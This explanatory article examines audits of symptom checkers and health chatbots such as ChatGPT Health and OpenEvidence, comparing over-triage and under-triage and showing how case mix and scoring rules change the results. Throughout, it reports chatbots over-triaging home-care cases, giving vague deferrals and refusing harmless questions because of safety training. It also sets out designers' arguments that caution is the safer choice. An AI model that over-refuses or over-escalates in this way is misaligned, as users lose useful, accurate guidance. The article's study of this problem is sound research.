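# Measuring the cost of excessive caution in health chatbots: lessons from symptom checker audits

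## Triage, over-triage and how an audit works

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Nurses do it at the door of an emergency department, and call handlers do it by telephone for people who have not yet decided whether to go anywhere. Patients receive advice about where to go and how soon, such as to stay at home, book an appointment, see a doctor tomorrow or go to hospital now. Each of these options is a triage level. England's NHS 111 telephone line took more than 1.27 million calls in September 2018. According to *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019), the service dispatched an ambulance for 13.2% of calls, recommended an emergency department for 9.5% and primary care for 58.7%, and directed 13.8% to no further service.

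Software now gives the same kind of advice. A symptom checker is a website or app that asks about symptoms and returns possible causes, advice on where to seek care, or both. General chatbots such as ChatGPT can do this too. Researchers audit both kinds of tool by writing patient cases, entering them into the tool and comparing its advice with what clinicians consider right. Advice more urgent than the clinicians' answer is over-triage, and advice less urgent is under-triage. Under-triage can delay treatment for a serious illness. Over-triage wastes patients' time, worries them and sometimes costs them money, and it takes up appointments and emergency beds. Chambers and colleagues found in their review that symptom checkers have tended to over-triage, at least compared with health professionals.

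### Fixed questions and free prose

A symptom checker asks the user a series of questions and then shows a result. Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, ran 50 cases through twelve such tools in February and March 2020. The tools asked 22 questions on average and took about two minutes. Seven gave both possible causes and triage advice, three gave only triage advice, and two mainly listed causes. The advice was often easy to place on a scale of urgency ("see a GP within 8hrs"), but some tools offered only "seek medical care".

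A chatbot replies in free text of any length rather than on a result screen, and one reply can contain several levels of urgency. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) give an example in *CARE-BENCH* from 20 May 2026, when they told ChatGPT-5.5 that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. The reply began with self-care (sit down, sip water, eat something light), followed by a long list of signs that should prompt a call to 911, then common harmless causes, and finally questions about food, headache and walking. Nothing in it appears to be wrong. But a dizzy reader could conclude either that they should lie down or that they should call an ambulance, and an auditor has to decide which the chatbot advised. Hua and colleagues think the chatbot should have asked the questions first, with a brief word on safety.

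More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), though that includes questions about lab results and exercise routines. Two surveys measured uses closer to triage. The US health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 27% had used AI in the past year to look up symptoms or health conditions, and 16% had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults that June, in which 15% said they used chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor and a quarter said they used them to diagnose symptoms.

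Personal symptoms also make up a sizeable share of the traffic in conversation logs. Hua and colleagues cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five were about the user's own symptoms or conditions. The personal share may be higher outside rich countries. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analyses 15,555 ChatGPT health conversations from four countries, including Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan, and finds that 46% to 64% were about the user's own health, counting general questions as well as symptoms.

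Some users do not see a clinician after consulting a chatbot. In the KFF poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a clinician. Gallup found that 14% of recent users, or about 14 million American adults, had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of AI advice.

### One case from start to finish

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) is an audit of the health interface that OpenAI built into ChatGPT. One of its 39 scenarios is a sore throat with a mild fever.

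An audit starts with a vignette, a short written patient case used as a test item. It gives an age, symptoms and some history, and the writer has a diagnosis in mind, here viral pharyngitis, a throat infection that normally clears up by itself. The team wrote two versions of every scenario, one with measurements such as temperature and laboratory values and one with only symptoms and history. They then made sixteen variants of each version by changing the patient's race, gender and two other details. The sore throat case therefore produced 32 prompts, and the full set contained 1,248.

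Next, clinicians decide what good advice would be. Their answer is the reference label: the triage level, or range of levels, that the audit counts as correct. This audit used four levels:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: get a doctor's appointment some time in the coming weeks
- C: see a doctor in the next 24 to 48 hours
- D: go straight to an emergency department

Three physicians classified each vignette independently and then agreed on an answer, using published guidelines as support. For the sore throat they chose A, citing the guideline from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. Some cases do not have a single answer. The physicians labelled a new daily headache B/C, and the audit accepted either.

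Someone then runs the case through the tool. With a symptom checker, this is data entry. In Ceney and colleagues' audit, one researcher without clinical training entered the cases while a colleague watched, and the team rechecked a sample of the runs. Of the 600 runs, 52 produced no result, mostly because a tool did not accept the patient's age. With a chatbot, the researcher pastes in a message. The ChatGPT Health team did this on 9–11 January 2026, opening a new conversation for each variant so that nothing from one patient could carry over to the next.

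Recording the advice is simple if the tool has to name a triage level. The prompts in the ChatGPT Health audit told the chatbot to give its advice as a single letter from A to D. Ordinary users do not ask for letters, and requiring one can change the advice. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the same asthma emergency fifty times. It recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in free text. Free-text replies take more work to record, because each one must be read and assigned a level. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two language models to do this, and the two agreed on 94.7% of replies.

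The last step is to compare the chatbot's advice with the label. If the chatbot tells our patient to rest, drink plenty and expect the throat to clear within a week, its advice is level A, which is correct. "See a doctor in the next day or two" is level C, two steps above the label, so it is over-triage. "Go to the emergency department" would be over-triage by three steps.

Refusals and deferrals do not fit on the triage scale. A refusal declines to address the health question, for example by saying that the chatbot cannot discuss medical matters. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) notes that safety training can make a chatbot refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. A deferral, such as "please consult a healthcare professional", sends the user to a clinician without saying how soon. The "seek medical care" screens that Ceney and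 colleagues encountered were deferrals. A deferral is too cautious for a sore throat labelled as needing no clinician, whatever urgency the user infers, but a patient with meningitis could take the same sentence to mean waiting for an appointment next week.

The audit reports results by medical field, and the infectious-disease group appears to consist only of the sore throat scenario. Of ChatGPT Health's 32 answers in that group, 19 were correct and 13 were over-triage.

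### Reference label against advice

Once every case is labelled and every reply recorded, the results fit in a grid. The number in brackets is how many levels the reply is from the label.

| Reference label | Advice: A, home | Advice: B, weeks | Advice: C, 24–48 hours | Advice: D, emergency | No level given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, home | correct | over-triage (1) | over-triage (2) | over-triage (3) | refusal or deferral |
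| B, weeks | under-triage (1) | correct | over-triage (1) | over-triage (2) | refusal or deferral |
| C, 24–48 hours | under-triage (2) | under-triage (1) | correct | over-triage (1) | refusal or deferral |
| D, emergency | under-triage (3) | under-triage (2) | under-triage (1) | correct | refusal or deferral |

The top row has no under-triage and the bottom row no over-triage, because staying at home is the least urgent advice on the scale and going to the emergency department is the most urgent. An error on a sore throat can therefore only be over-triage, and an error on a stroke only under-triage, so the choice of cases considerably affects how many of each error an audit counts.

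The effect of case mix on the overall error rate is easy to work out. The audit of ChatGPT Health gives error rates for each of four triage levels, counting only cases with a single correct label. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four levels for a larger test set, which includes 527 such cases. The table applies the audit's error rates to the case mix in *AcuityBench*.

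| Reference label | Over-triage rate, ChatGPT Health | Under-triage rate, ChatGPT Health | Share of cases in that audit | Share of cases in AcuityBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, home | 64.8% | impossible | 26.7% | 14.6% |
| B, weeks | 0.8% | 6.2% | 26.7% | 20.9% |
| C, 24–48 hours | 21.9% | 1.2% | 33.3% | 14.8% |
| D, emergency | impossible | 51.6% | 13.3% | 49.7% |

The overall over-triage and under-triage rates are averages of the rates at each triage level, weighted by the share of cases at that level, so they depend on the mix of cases. On the audit's own mix, ChatGPT Health over-triaged 24.8% of cases and under-triaged 9.0%, which makes it look overcautious. Applying the same level-by-level rates to the AcuityBench mix gives 12.9% over-triage and 27.1% under-triage, which makes it look reckless.

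This calculation does not predict how ChatGPT Health would do on AcuityBench, because only 12 of AcuityBench's 262 clear emergencies come from the ChatGPT Health audit. The 51.6% under-triage rate is based on just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), both at a stage where the danger was still to come. The team also tried four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 runs. If the bottom row had included those runs, its under-triage rate would have been 17%. The totals therefore depend on which emergencies are in the set as well as how many. For comparison, NHS 111 sent an ambulance or recommended an emergency department for about 23% of its callers, which falls between the shares of emergencies in the two test sets.

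### The tool that sends everyone to hospital

A program that ignored what the user typed and always printed "go to the emergency department" would never miss an emergency. Its under-triage rate on the AcuityBench cases would be zero, which none of the twelve language models that Linzmayer and colleagues tested achieved. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 2.5% when choosing among the four levels. The program's advice would also be exactly right in 49.7% of cases, because that is the share of emergencies. The least accurate model, Llama 3.3 70B, was right in 53.3%. The program's score would vary with the share of emergencies, from 75% on the cases taken from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of test conversations, to 23% on those from a Reddit forum.

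Some published measures would rate such a program as perfect. Ceney and colleagues counted advice as safe if it was at least as urgent as the guidance required. By that definition no advice on a self-care case can be unsafe, and the twelve symptom checkers duly scored 141 out of 141 on those cases, although they gave the correct level in only 69. Over all cases their average was 82.6%. The program would have got 100%. (The researchers did report accuracy and extra use of services alongside, so their readers could see the other half of the picture.)

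Developers face the same problem when they use a computer to search for the best triage program. In *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026), the score to maximise gave 85% of the weight to overall accuracy and 15% to the share of emergencies caught. The researchers still added a rule rejecting any program with accuracy below 50%, to keep out programs that always answer "emergency". Whether such a rule works again depends on the mix of cases. With a mix like that in the HealthBench part of AcuityBench, a program that always answers "emergency" would pass.

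No real chatbot sends everyone to emergency care, but across the fifteen chatbots in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage*, those that missed fewer emergencies leaned further towards over-triage. Some over-triage is defensible, because a missed emergency is usually worse than a wasted trip. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) explains that the worse a missed emergency is relative to a needless referral, the lower the probability of an emergency at which a system should send someone to hospital. Still, the developers of Omaolo, a Finnish symptom checker, had two goals when they planned its validation in *User-Initiated Symptom Assessment With an Electronic Symptom Checker*: it should recommend urgent care when the patient needs it, and it should avoid unnecessary use of health services. A test that counts only missed emergencies checks only the first goal, so a tool that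 sends everyone to emergency care, even for a sore throat, scores as well as one that recognises every emergency.

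## What audits found in symptom checkers

Audits of this kind began with Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*. The team, at Harvard Medical School, entered 45 vignettes into 23 free symptom checkers. Fifteen cases were emergencies, such as a blood clot in the lung, fifteen needed a clinician but not at once, such as a middle ear infection, and fifteen could be managed at home, such as a viral cold. The three triage levels, one fewer than in the ChatGPT Health audit, were emergency care (which included seeing a GP immediately), non-emergency care, and self-care (which included a trip to the pharmacy). Most later studies copied the procedure, according to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (2026), and many reused the cases, although these are tidier than real complaints.

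Fifteen of the 23 tools gave triage advice, and it was right in 57% of 532 runs. Accuracy was 80% for emergencies, 55% for non-emergencies and 33% for self-care cases.

The tools gave wrong advice 231 times. Using the audit's data, Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues (2021) counted 182 over-triage errors and 49 under-triage errors in *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*. Half of all the errors (116) were on self-care cases, where over-triage is the only possible error. But the case mix does not explain the overall tendency to over-triage. The set has as many emergencies as self-care cases, so a tool that answered at random would over-triage and under-triage about equally often.

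Four of the fifteen tools (iTriage, Isabel, Symcat and Symptomate) never recommended self-care. iTriage advised emergency care in all 43 cases it processed and was right in 14 of them. These four tools made 47 of the 116 errors on self-care cases. The other eleven recommended self-care in 46% of the cases where it was enough.

### Would people do better without a tool?

According to Medical Xpress' *How accurate are symptom checkers?* (2015), the Harvard researchers considered the tools, which scored 57%, roughly equivalent to the telephone triage lines that primary care practices use. Schmieding and colleagues instead compared the tools with the judgement of people who might use them. In March 2020 they recruited 91 American adults without medical training on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to assign the same 45 cases to the same three levels. They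 translated the medical terms into plain English ("runny nose" for "rhinorrhea") and paid a bonus to anyone who matched the tools' average.

| | 15 symptom checkers (2015 data) | 91 lay people (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all cases | 58.0% | 60.9% |
| Correct, emergencies | 80.6% | 67.5% |
| Correct, non-emergencies | 58.5% | 68.4% |
| Correct, self-care cases | 30.6% | 46.7% |
| Over-triage, all cases | 34.2% | 23.5% |
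| Under-triage, all cases | 9.2% | 15.9% |
| Self-care cases sent to emergency care | 24.7% | 4.1% |

(The accuracy figures for the tools differ slightly from Semigran's because they give each tool equal weight, however many cases it processed.)

The tools and lay people had about the same overall accuracy, but the tools caught more emergencies and over-triaged more. The widest gap, shown in the bottom row, was in self-care cases, which the tools sent to emergency care six times as often as lay people did.

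Lay people also erred toward caution, over-triaging about one and a half times as often as they under-triaged. *The Triage Capability of Laypersons* also found them overcautious about whether they needed medical care at all, though they missed a considerable share of emergencies. They made most of their over-triage errors when they felt certain, so the people a tool could best reassure may never consult one. The comparison may overstate lay people's ability, because reading "back pain" in a survey is different from having it, as Schmieding and colleagues acknowledge.

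Five tools were more accurate than the average participant, and four of them also over-triaged less. Two of the five processed only 14 or 15 cases, so their individual scores are uncertain. Still, the most accurate tools in this group were not the most cautious.

### The same cases five years later

In the second half of 2020, a research assistant entered the same 45 cases into 22 symptom checkers. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2022) reports that the median tool was right in 55.8% of cases, compared with 59.1% in 2015.

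Between 2015 and 2020, the mix of errors changed much more than the accuracy. Median emergency sensitivity, the share of true emergencies that a tool sends to emergency care, fell from 85.7% to 51.9%. The false-alarm rate, the share of non-emergencies that it sends there, fell from 17.9% to 6.7%. Among tools that could recommend self-care, the number of over-triage errors for every under-triage error fell from 2.82 to 1.11.

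The next table shows what those tools advised, eleven of them in 2015 and seventeen in 2020.

| Reference label | Year | Advice: emergency care | Advice: non-emergency care | Advice: self-care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 2015 | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| Emergency | 2020 | 57% | 40% | 3% |
| Non-emergency | 2015 | 32% | 58% | 10% |
| Non-emergency | 2020 | 13% | 72% | 16% |
| Self-care | 2015 | 18% | 36% | 46% |
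| Self-care | 2020 | 3% | 51% | 46% |

The last two rows show that the tools had not become less cautious in every way. In both years they sent 54% of the self-care patients to a clinician. In 2015 they told a third of those patients to seek emergency care, and in 2020 hardly any. This is an improvement for emergency departments but probably makes things worse for GP surgeries, which now get the patients who would previously have gone to hospital.

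It is hard to say how much of this change came from the tools themselves. Only eight of the fifteen tools from 2015 were still available, and the new search left out apps with few downloads or poor ratings. The scoring rule had also changed. When a tool gave different advice for different possible illnesses, Semigran and colleagues recorded the most urgent advice, while the 2020 team recorded the advice for the illness listed first. This difference makes the older tools look more cautious, although it affected only three of the 2020 apps. The best support for a real shift is an Australian audit from the same year by Hill and colleagues, which used some of the same cases. It found a median emergency sensitivity of 61.5% and a median false-alarm rate of 4.5%.

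By 2020, symptom checkers' errors had become similar to those of lay people, so it is unclear what a user gains by consulting one. Four of the 22 tools were better than the median lay person at telling emergencies from other cases, and five were better at telling whether the patient needed any care at all, but none were better at both.

### How systematic is over-triage?

In the 2015 data, 13 of the 15 tools over-triaged more often than they under-triaged. The exceptions were Drugs.com and Family Doctor. A Hong Kong team later ran emergency department records through the same two tools. *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers* (Riboli-Sasco, 2023) reports that Drugs.com under-triaged 24% of these cases and Family Doctor 45%. Emergency patients leave more room for under-triage than the 2015 vignettes do, but both tools erred in the same direction on two quite different sets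 of cases, so the tendency seems to come partly from the tools themselves.

Studies of symptom checkers have had mixed results. Riboli-Sasco reviewed 14 studies, nine of which measured over-triage and under-triage. Five of those nine found a tendency to over-triage.

The type of illness also matters, since a tool can apparently be too cautious about colds but not cautious enough about eye conditions. Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, reviewed ten studies of 48 tools, with average triage accuracy between 48.8% and 90.1%. In two studies of general medical cases, the tools did better on emergencies than on other cases, as one would expect of cautious tools. In a study of eye conditions, WebMD's symptom checker did worse on emergencies, giving the right advice for 39% of them compared with 88% of other cases.

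*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, reports the largest spread. Accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% for symptom checkers, from 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and from 47.3% to 62.4% for lay people. The language models were from the GPT-3 to GPT-4 generation, so their scores are out of date. The range for lay people is narrow partly because it covers group averages, while the range for symptom checkers covers individual tools.

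A single tool's score can vary widely between studies. Symptomate's ranged from 11.5% to 77.8%. The low figure comes from a 2020 study by Gilbert and colleagues that used 200 cases and six triage levels, which make an exact match harder than three levels would. Riboli-Sasco and colleagues report 97.8% for Symptomate in the same study. Kopka and colleagues give the average for all the tools in it as 25.9%, while both other reviews give 90.1%. Most likely, the low figures count only advice that was exactly right, while the high ones count all safe advice, including over-triage. If so, Symptomate ranked last for exact matches and first for safety, as one would expect of a very cautious tool. A reader who saw only the 90.1% average could overestimate how often the tools chose the right triage level.

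In nearly every set of cases, symptom checkers are poor at telling people to stay at home. In the studies that Kopka and colleagues reviewed, they were right in an average of 42.1% of self-care cases, against 74.5% of emergencies. Lay people were right in 35.6% of self-care cases and the early language models in only 10.8%. The twelve tools that Ceney and colleagues tested in early 2020 had the same weakness. They over-triaged only somewhat more often than they under-triaged (112 times against 78), but 72 of the 112 over-triage errors (64%) were on self-care cases, the same share as in the 2015 audit.

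Tests with real patients are rarer, and they disagree on whether symptom checkers over-triage more often than they under-triage. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found only four studies in ordinary primary care, published between 2018 and 2024, all of tools that follow fixed rules. Omaolo, the Finnish symptom checker, over-triaged 29% of 877 patients and under-triaged 17.2%, judged against a nurse's assessment. A Dutch app called "Should I see a doctor?" over-triaged 8% of 126 users and under-triaged 11%. It also got 74% of self-care cases right, according to *Self-triage for acute primary care via a smartphone application*. The Dutch comparison had only two levels, to call a doctor or not, so the app could not over-triage anyone who needed to call.

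The measured rate of over-triage depends heavily on the number of triage levels. *Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App for Walk-in Patients* compared the advice of Ada, a widely used app, with nurses' triage in an emergency department. Ada over-triaged 57.1% of 378 patients, but the scale had eight levels and advice even one level too high counted as an error. (In another study with emergency patients, GPs who triaged by intuition over-triaged 42.1%.) Ada did much better in *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* (2025), which used 51 vignettes and tested only whether the tool could tell emergencies from cases for a GP. It recognised 13 of the 14 emergencies and raised a false alarm in three or four of the other 37 cases, depending on who entered them. The vignettes included no self-care cases, which symptom checkers handle worst.

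Newer tools can still be very cautious. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* (2026) found that a new app for emergency department patients missed few urgent cases but often over-triaged, especially for headache and low back pain.

In everyday use, some symptom checkers rarely advise people to stay at home. *Use Characteristics and Triage Acuity of a Digital Symptom Checker* covers 26,646 assessments in a large American health system. The chatbot told 1.0% of users that they could manage safely at home and sent 12.9% to a pharmacy. It told the other 86% to see or call a clinician, most often on the same day. Nobody checked what care these users needed, so the data cannot prove over-triage, but the advice would be justified only if the users were unusually sick.

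### The designers' case for caution

Developers have good reasons to err on the side of caution. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) write in *Symptom checkers* that recommending a clinician only when the case for it is strong takes pressure off health services but leaves some users without treatment they need, while recommending one for almost every complaint protects the developer from bad publicity and legal trouble. Riboli-Sasco likewise attributes over-triage to concerns about patient safety and product liability. Companies risk more by missing an emergency than by sending someone to a GP unnecessarily, which seldom makes the news. Wallace and colleagues, for example, mention press reports that the British app Babylon had mistaken heart attacks for panic attacks.

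A symptom checker also has less to go on than a doctor. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues note that a doctor can see how ill the patient looks, notice how they describe the pain, examine them and compare this illness with earlier ones. An app has only the answers to its questions, so advice that would be too cautious from a doctor who has examined the patient may be reasonable from an app. The study of Ada in the emergency department defends the app's high over-triage rate on similar grounds, since Ada is meant to advise people at home and the nurses had the patient in front of them.

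Vignettes can also be unfair to a cautious tool. The person who labels the case usually knows the diagnosis, while the tool is given only the early symptoms. Schmieding and colleagues point out in the 2020 follow-up that more than one level of urgency may be defensible at that stage.

These arguments justify some over-triage, but uncertainty about the illness cannot account for all of it. In 57 runs in the 2015 audit, a tool listed the correct illness first but gave the wrong level of urgency. The advice was too urgent in 52 of them. Some of that advice may have been meant to cover a more dangerous illness further down the list, but a tool that never recommends self-care tells users to seek care whatever illnesses it lists. By 2020 such errors were almost evenly split, with 46 of 88 too urgent.

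Too much caution also makes the advice less informative. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends 85% of its users to a clinician, a proportion taken from published studies. If 20 of every 100 users need a clinician and the tool catches 18 of them, then 67 of the 85 people it sends did not need to go. The tool tells only 13 of the 80 people who could have stayed at home, or 16%, that they can do so. Even if half of all users needed a clinician and the tool caught every one of them, that share would be only 30%.

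Advice to see a doctor then gives users very little information about whether they need to. In the first example, 18 of the 85 people who get that advice (21%) need a clinician, compared with 20% of all users.

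## What audits find in health chatbots

Chatbots also tend to send people to a clinician when they could stay at home. The best-known evidence is a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, ran the test from 9 to 11 January and published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* in *Nature Medicine* in February. Its two main figures, 64.8% over-triage in home-care cases and 51.6% under-triage in emergencies, are both based on very few cases.

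The main test used 30 scenarios, each written once with measurements and once without. Each of the resulting 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether something like a lack of insurance or transport made care hard to reach. Half of the vignettes had one correct triage level and half had two adjacent ones. Both headline rates come from the half with one correct level. The other 288 prompts in the full set of 1,248 came from nine scenarios that the team wrote during peer review and ran on 27 January. Four of these were textbook emergencies and five were about suicidal thoughts.

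### The four home-care scenarios

The over-triage rate of 64.8% is 83 of 128 responses, and these came from four scenarios.

| Scenario | Over-triaged, out of 32 responses |
|---|---|
| Bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult | 31 |
| Palpitations from harmless extra heartbeats | 20 |
| Blood in the urine after exercise | 19 |
| Sore throat with mild fever | 13 |

(The team published these results by medical field. The figure for palpitations is what remains of the 83 after subtracting the other three scenarios.)

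ChatGPT Health over-triaged much less often when it had clinical measurements. When the prompt gave only symptoms and history, it over-triaged in 61 of 64 responses, or 95.3%. When the prompt also gave vital signs, examination findings and laboratory values, the rate was 34.4%, or 22 of 64. Most of those 22 must have been for rectal bleeding, because the chatbot over-triaged that scenario in all but one of its 32 runs. In the other three scenarios, the rate fell from at least 94% without measurements to at most 15% with them. So with measurements, ChatGPT Health could usually recognise a harmless sore throat. As the team points out, most consumers have no laboratory results or vital signs to enter, so the over-triage rate for people at home is probably closer to 95.3%.

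The label for rectal bleeding is debatable. The team gives the diagnosis as "Hemorrhoids vs colorectal concern", and one of the two guidelines it cites covers suspected cancer. Some doctors would surely want to see this patient at some point. Without this scenario, the over-triage rate falls but is still 54%.

A more serious doubt is whether four scenarios can represent home-care cases in general. According to the team's study log, ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. When Linzmayer and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on the 77 home-care cases in AcuityBench, it was wrong on 13%. Only eight of those cases come from the Mount Sinai test. They also used different prompts and ran the model without the ChatGPT Health interface, so the two results are not directly comparable. But the gap between 13% and 65% suggests that the cases and the set-up matter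 at least as much as the model.

ChatGPT Health was also too cautious with some patients who did need a doctor. In 35 of the 160 responses where the right answer was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, it sent the patient to the emergency department. Twenty-two of the 35 were about Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness of one side of the face that usually gets better. Facial weakness can also be a sign of stroke, so this advice is easier to defend than urgent care for a sore throat. ChatGPT Health made another 15 emergency referrals in 64 responses about a new daily headache or painless blood in the urine, two scenarios where an appointment either within 48 hours or within weeks was acceptable.

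But in cases that needed an appointment within weeks, only one response in 128 was too urgent. The chatbot's advice therefore tended towards the middle of the scale, too urgent for the mildest cases and not urgent enough for some of the most serious. The team suggests that mild and extreme cases may be rare in the data developers use to train such models. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

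### The two emergency scenarios

ChatGPT Health under-triaged patients in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). All 33 told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and 28 were about asthma. The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient's oxygen is low and carbon dioxide is building up in the blood, which is a warning of respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health often mentioned the warning signs but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

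The other five missed emergencies involved a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis. The chatbot missed none of these emergencies when it had only the symptoms, but missed five of 16 when it also had laboratory values. In some replies, it correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis but said it could wait a day or two. Across both scenarios, the under-triage rate was 46.9% without measurements and 56.2% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

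One of the journal's reviewers objected that the emergencies covered only two conditions and that asthma dominated the result. The reviewer also said that the 16 variants had hardly changed the advice, so the team had not really run 960 separate tests of the chatbot. This criticism is fair. The under-triage rate would be 16% for ketoacidosis alone and 88% for asthma alone. In their reply, published with *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the researchers accepted that the sample was small but argued that the errors were unambiguous and could harm patients.

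The team also noted that ChatGPT Health never missed the four textbook emergencies. They conclude that it recognises classic presentations but fails when the danger lies in how the illness will develop. That conclusion is based on only six scenarios, and OpenAI may have changed the model between the two sets of runs.

The variants had one clear effect. In cases with two acceptable levels, the advice differed from the baseline in 13.3% of responses when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, against 3.3% otherwise. About half of all these shifts were towards less urgent care. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. ChatGPT Health's own confidence was no guide to its errors: it averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the small difference disappeared when the team compared answers to the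 same vignette. (The chatbots in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* likewise reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies that they missed.)

ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user describes suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in only four of 14 vignettes about such thoughts, and not reliably in the most dangerous ones. The researchers regarded this as possibly the most serious failure they found.

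### Headlines and OpenAI's reply

News reports mostly led with the missed emergencies. A British website for doctors ran the headline *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, and Digital Health ran *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) also opened with the missed emergencies. Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, mentioned later in its article that the tool had been right in only 35% of non-urgent cases.

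The reporters were largely following the researchers. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), states that the tool under-triaged more than half of the emergencies but gives no figure for over-triage. In it, Ramaswamy says the study began with the question of whether ChatGPT Health would clearly tell someone with a real emergency to go to hospital. The manuscript's title originally included "Under-triage in consumer-facing artificial intelligence", but the team chose a neutral title after a reviewer called the original too general. The press release's only hint of over-triage is a remark about "missed emergencies" and "needless alarm" by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who was not involved in the study.

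In the cases with one correct answer, the chatbot gave advice that was too urgent 119 times and not urgent enough 43 times, so the headlines misled readers about how it usually errs. Their emphasis on missed emergencies is reasonable, because a missed case of respiratory failure can kill someone and an unnecessary appointment rarely does. But a reader who knew only the headlines might reasonably have asked OpenAI to make the chatbot more cautious, which could have made overly urgent advice even more common.

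The reports also differed on how many people the findings affected. The press release stated that about 40 million people used ChatGPT Health every day. Advisory Board gave that figure for everyone who asked ChatGPT about health. The British doctors' website reported that only a small group of early users had access to ChatGPT Health, so the 40 million figure almost certainly refers to ChatGPT as a whole.

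OpenAI told Pulse that it welcomed independent research and continually updates the model, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The objection about typical use has some merit. The prompts told the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. They also restricted it to the information in the message, which, as *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) notes, prevents a consumer assistant from using web sources. The asthma case accounts for most of the under-triage, and GPT-5.2 got it right every time when Fraile Navarro and colleagues let it answer in free text.

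The Mount Sinai team had argued the opposite, expecting more errors with the vague and incomplete messages that real people write than with its complete, well-organised vignettes. The journal's editors asked for data on actual use, and the team answered that none were available. Without such data, neither side can show which effect is larger.

### The same cases on OpenEvidence

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) put the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that bases its answers on sources it retrieves. Two of the researchers, Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang, had also worked on the ChatGPT Health test.

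| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Home-care cases over-triaged | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| Without measurements | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| With measurements | 34.4% | 57.8% |
| Emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
| Without measurements | 46.9% | 25% |
| With measurements | 56.2% | 0% |
| Correct, all cases with one right answer | 66.2% | 71.3% |

OpenEvidence missed about a quarter as many emergencies as ChatGPT Health and over-triaged home-care cases about as often. This suggests that OpenEvidence is better at recognising asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies, because a tool that was only more cautious should also have raised more false alarms in mild cases. The comparison depends on those two conditions alone, and the two teams collected their results at different times.

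Measurements reduced both under-triage and over-triage by OpenEvidence, but over-triage fell by only 21 percentage points, compared with 61 for ChatGPT Health. Even with full laboratory results and normal access to medical literature, OpenEvidence told most patients who needed only home care to see a clinician. This caution might be sensible in a tool for doctors, who can overrule it, but a patient would have less reason to overrule it.

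OpenEvidence declined to choose a level in 65 of the 960 responses, all in cases where it had symptoms without measurements and the patient needed home care or a routine appointment. The rates in the table exclude these responses. This makes almost no difference in the home-care cases, because the published percentages imply only three refusals there.

### Does over-triage persist in newer models?

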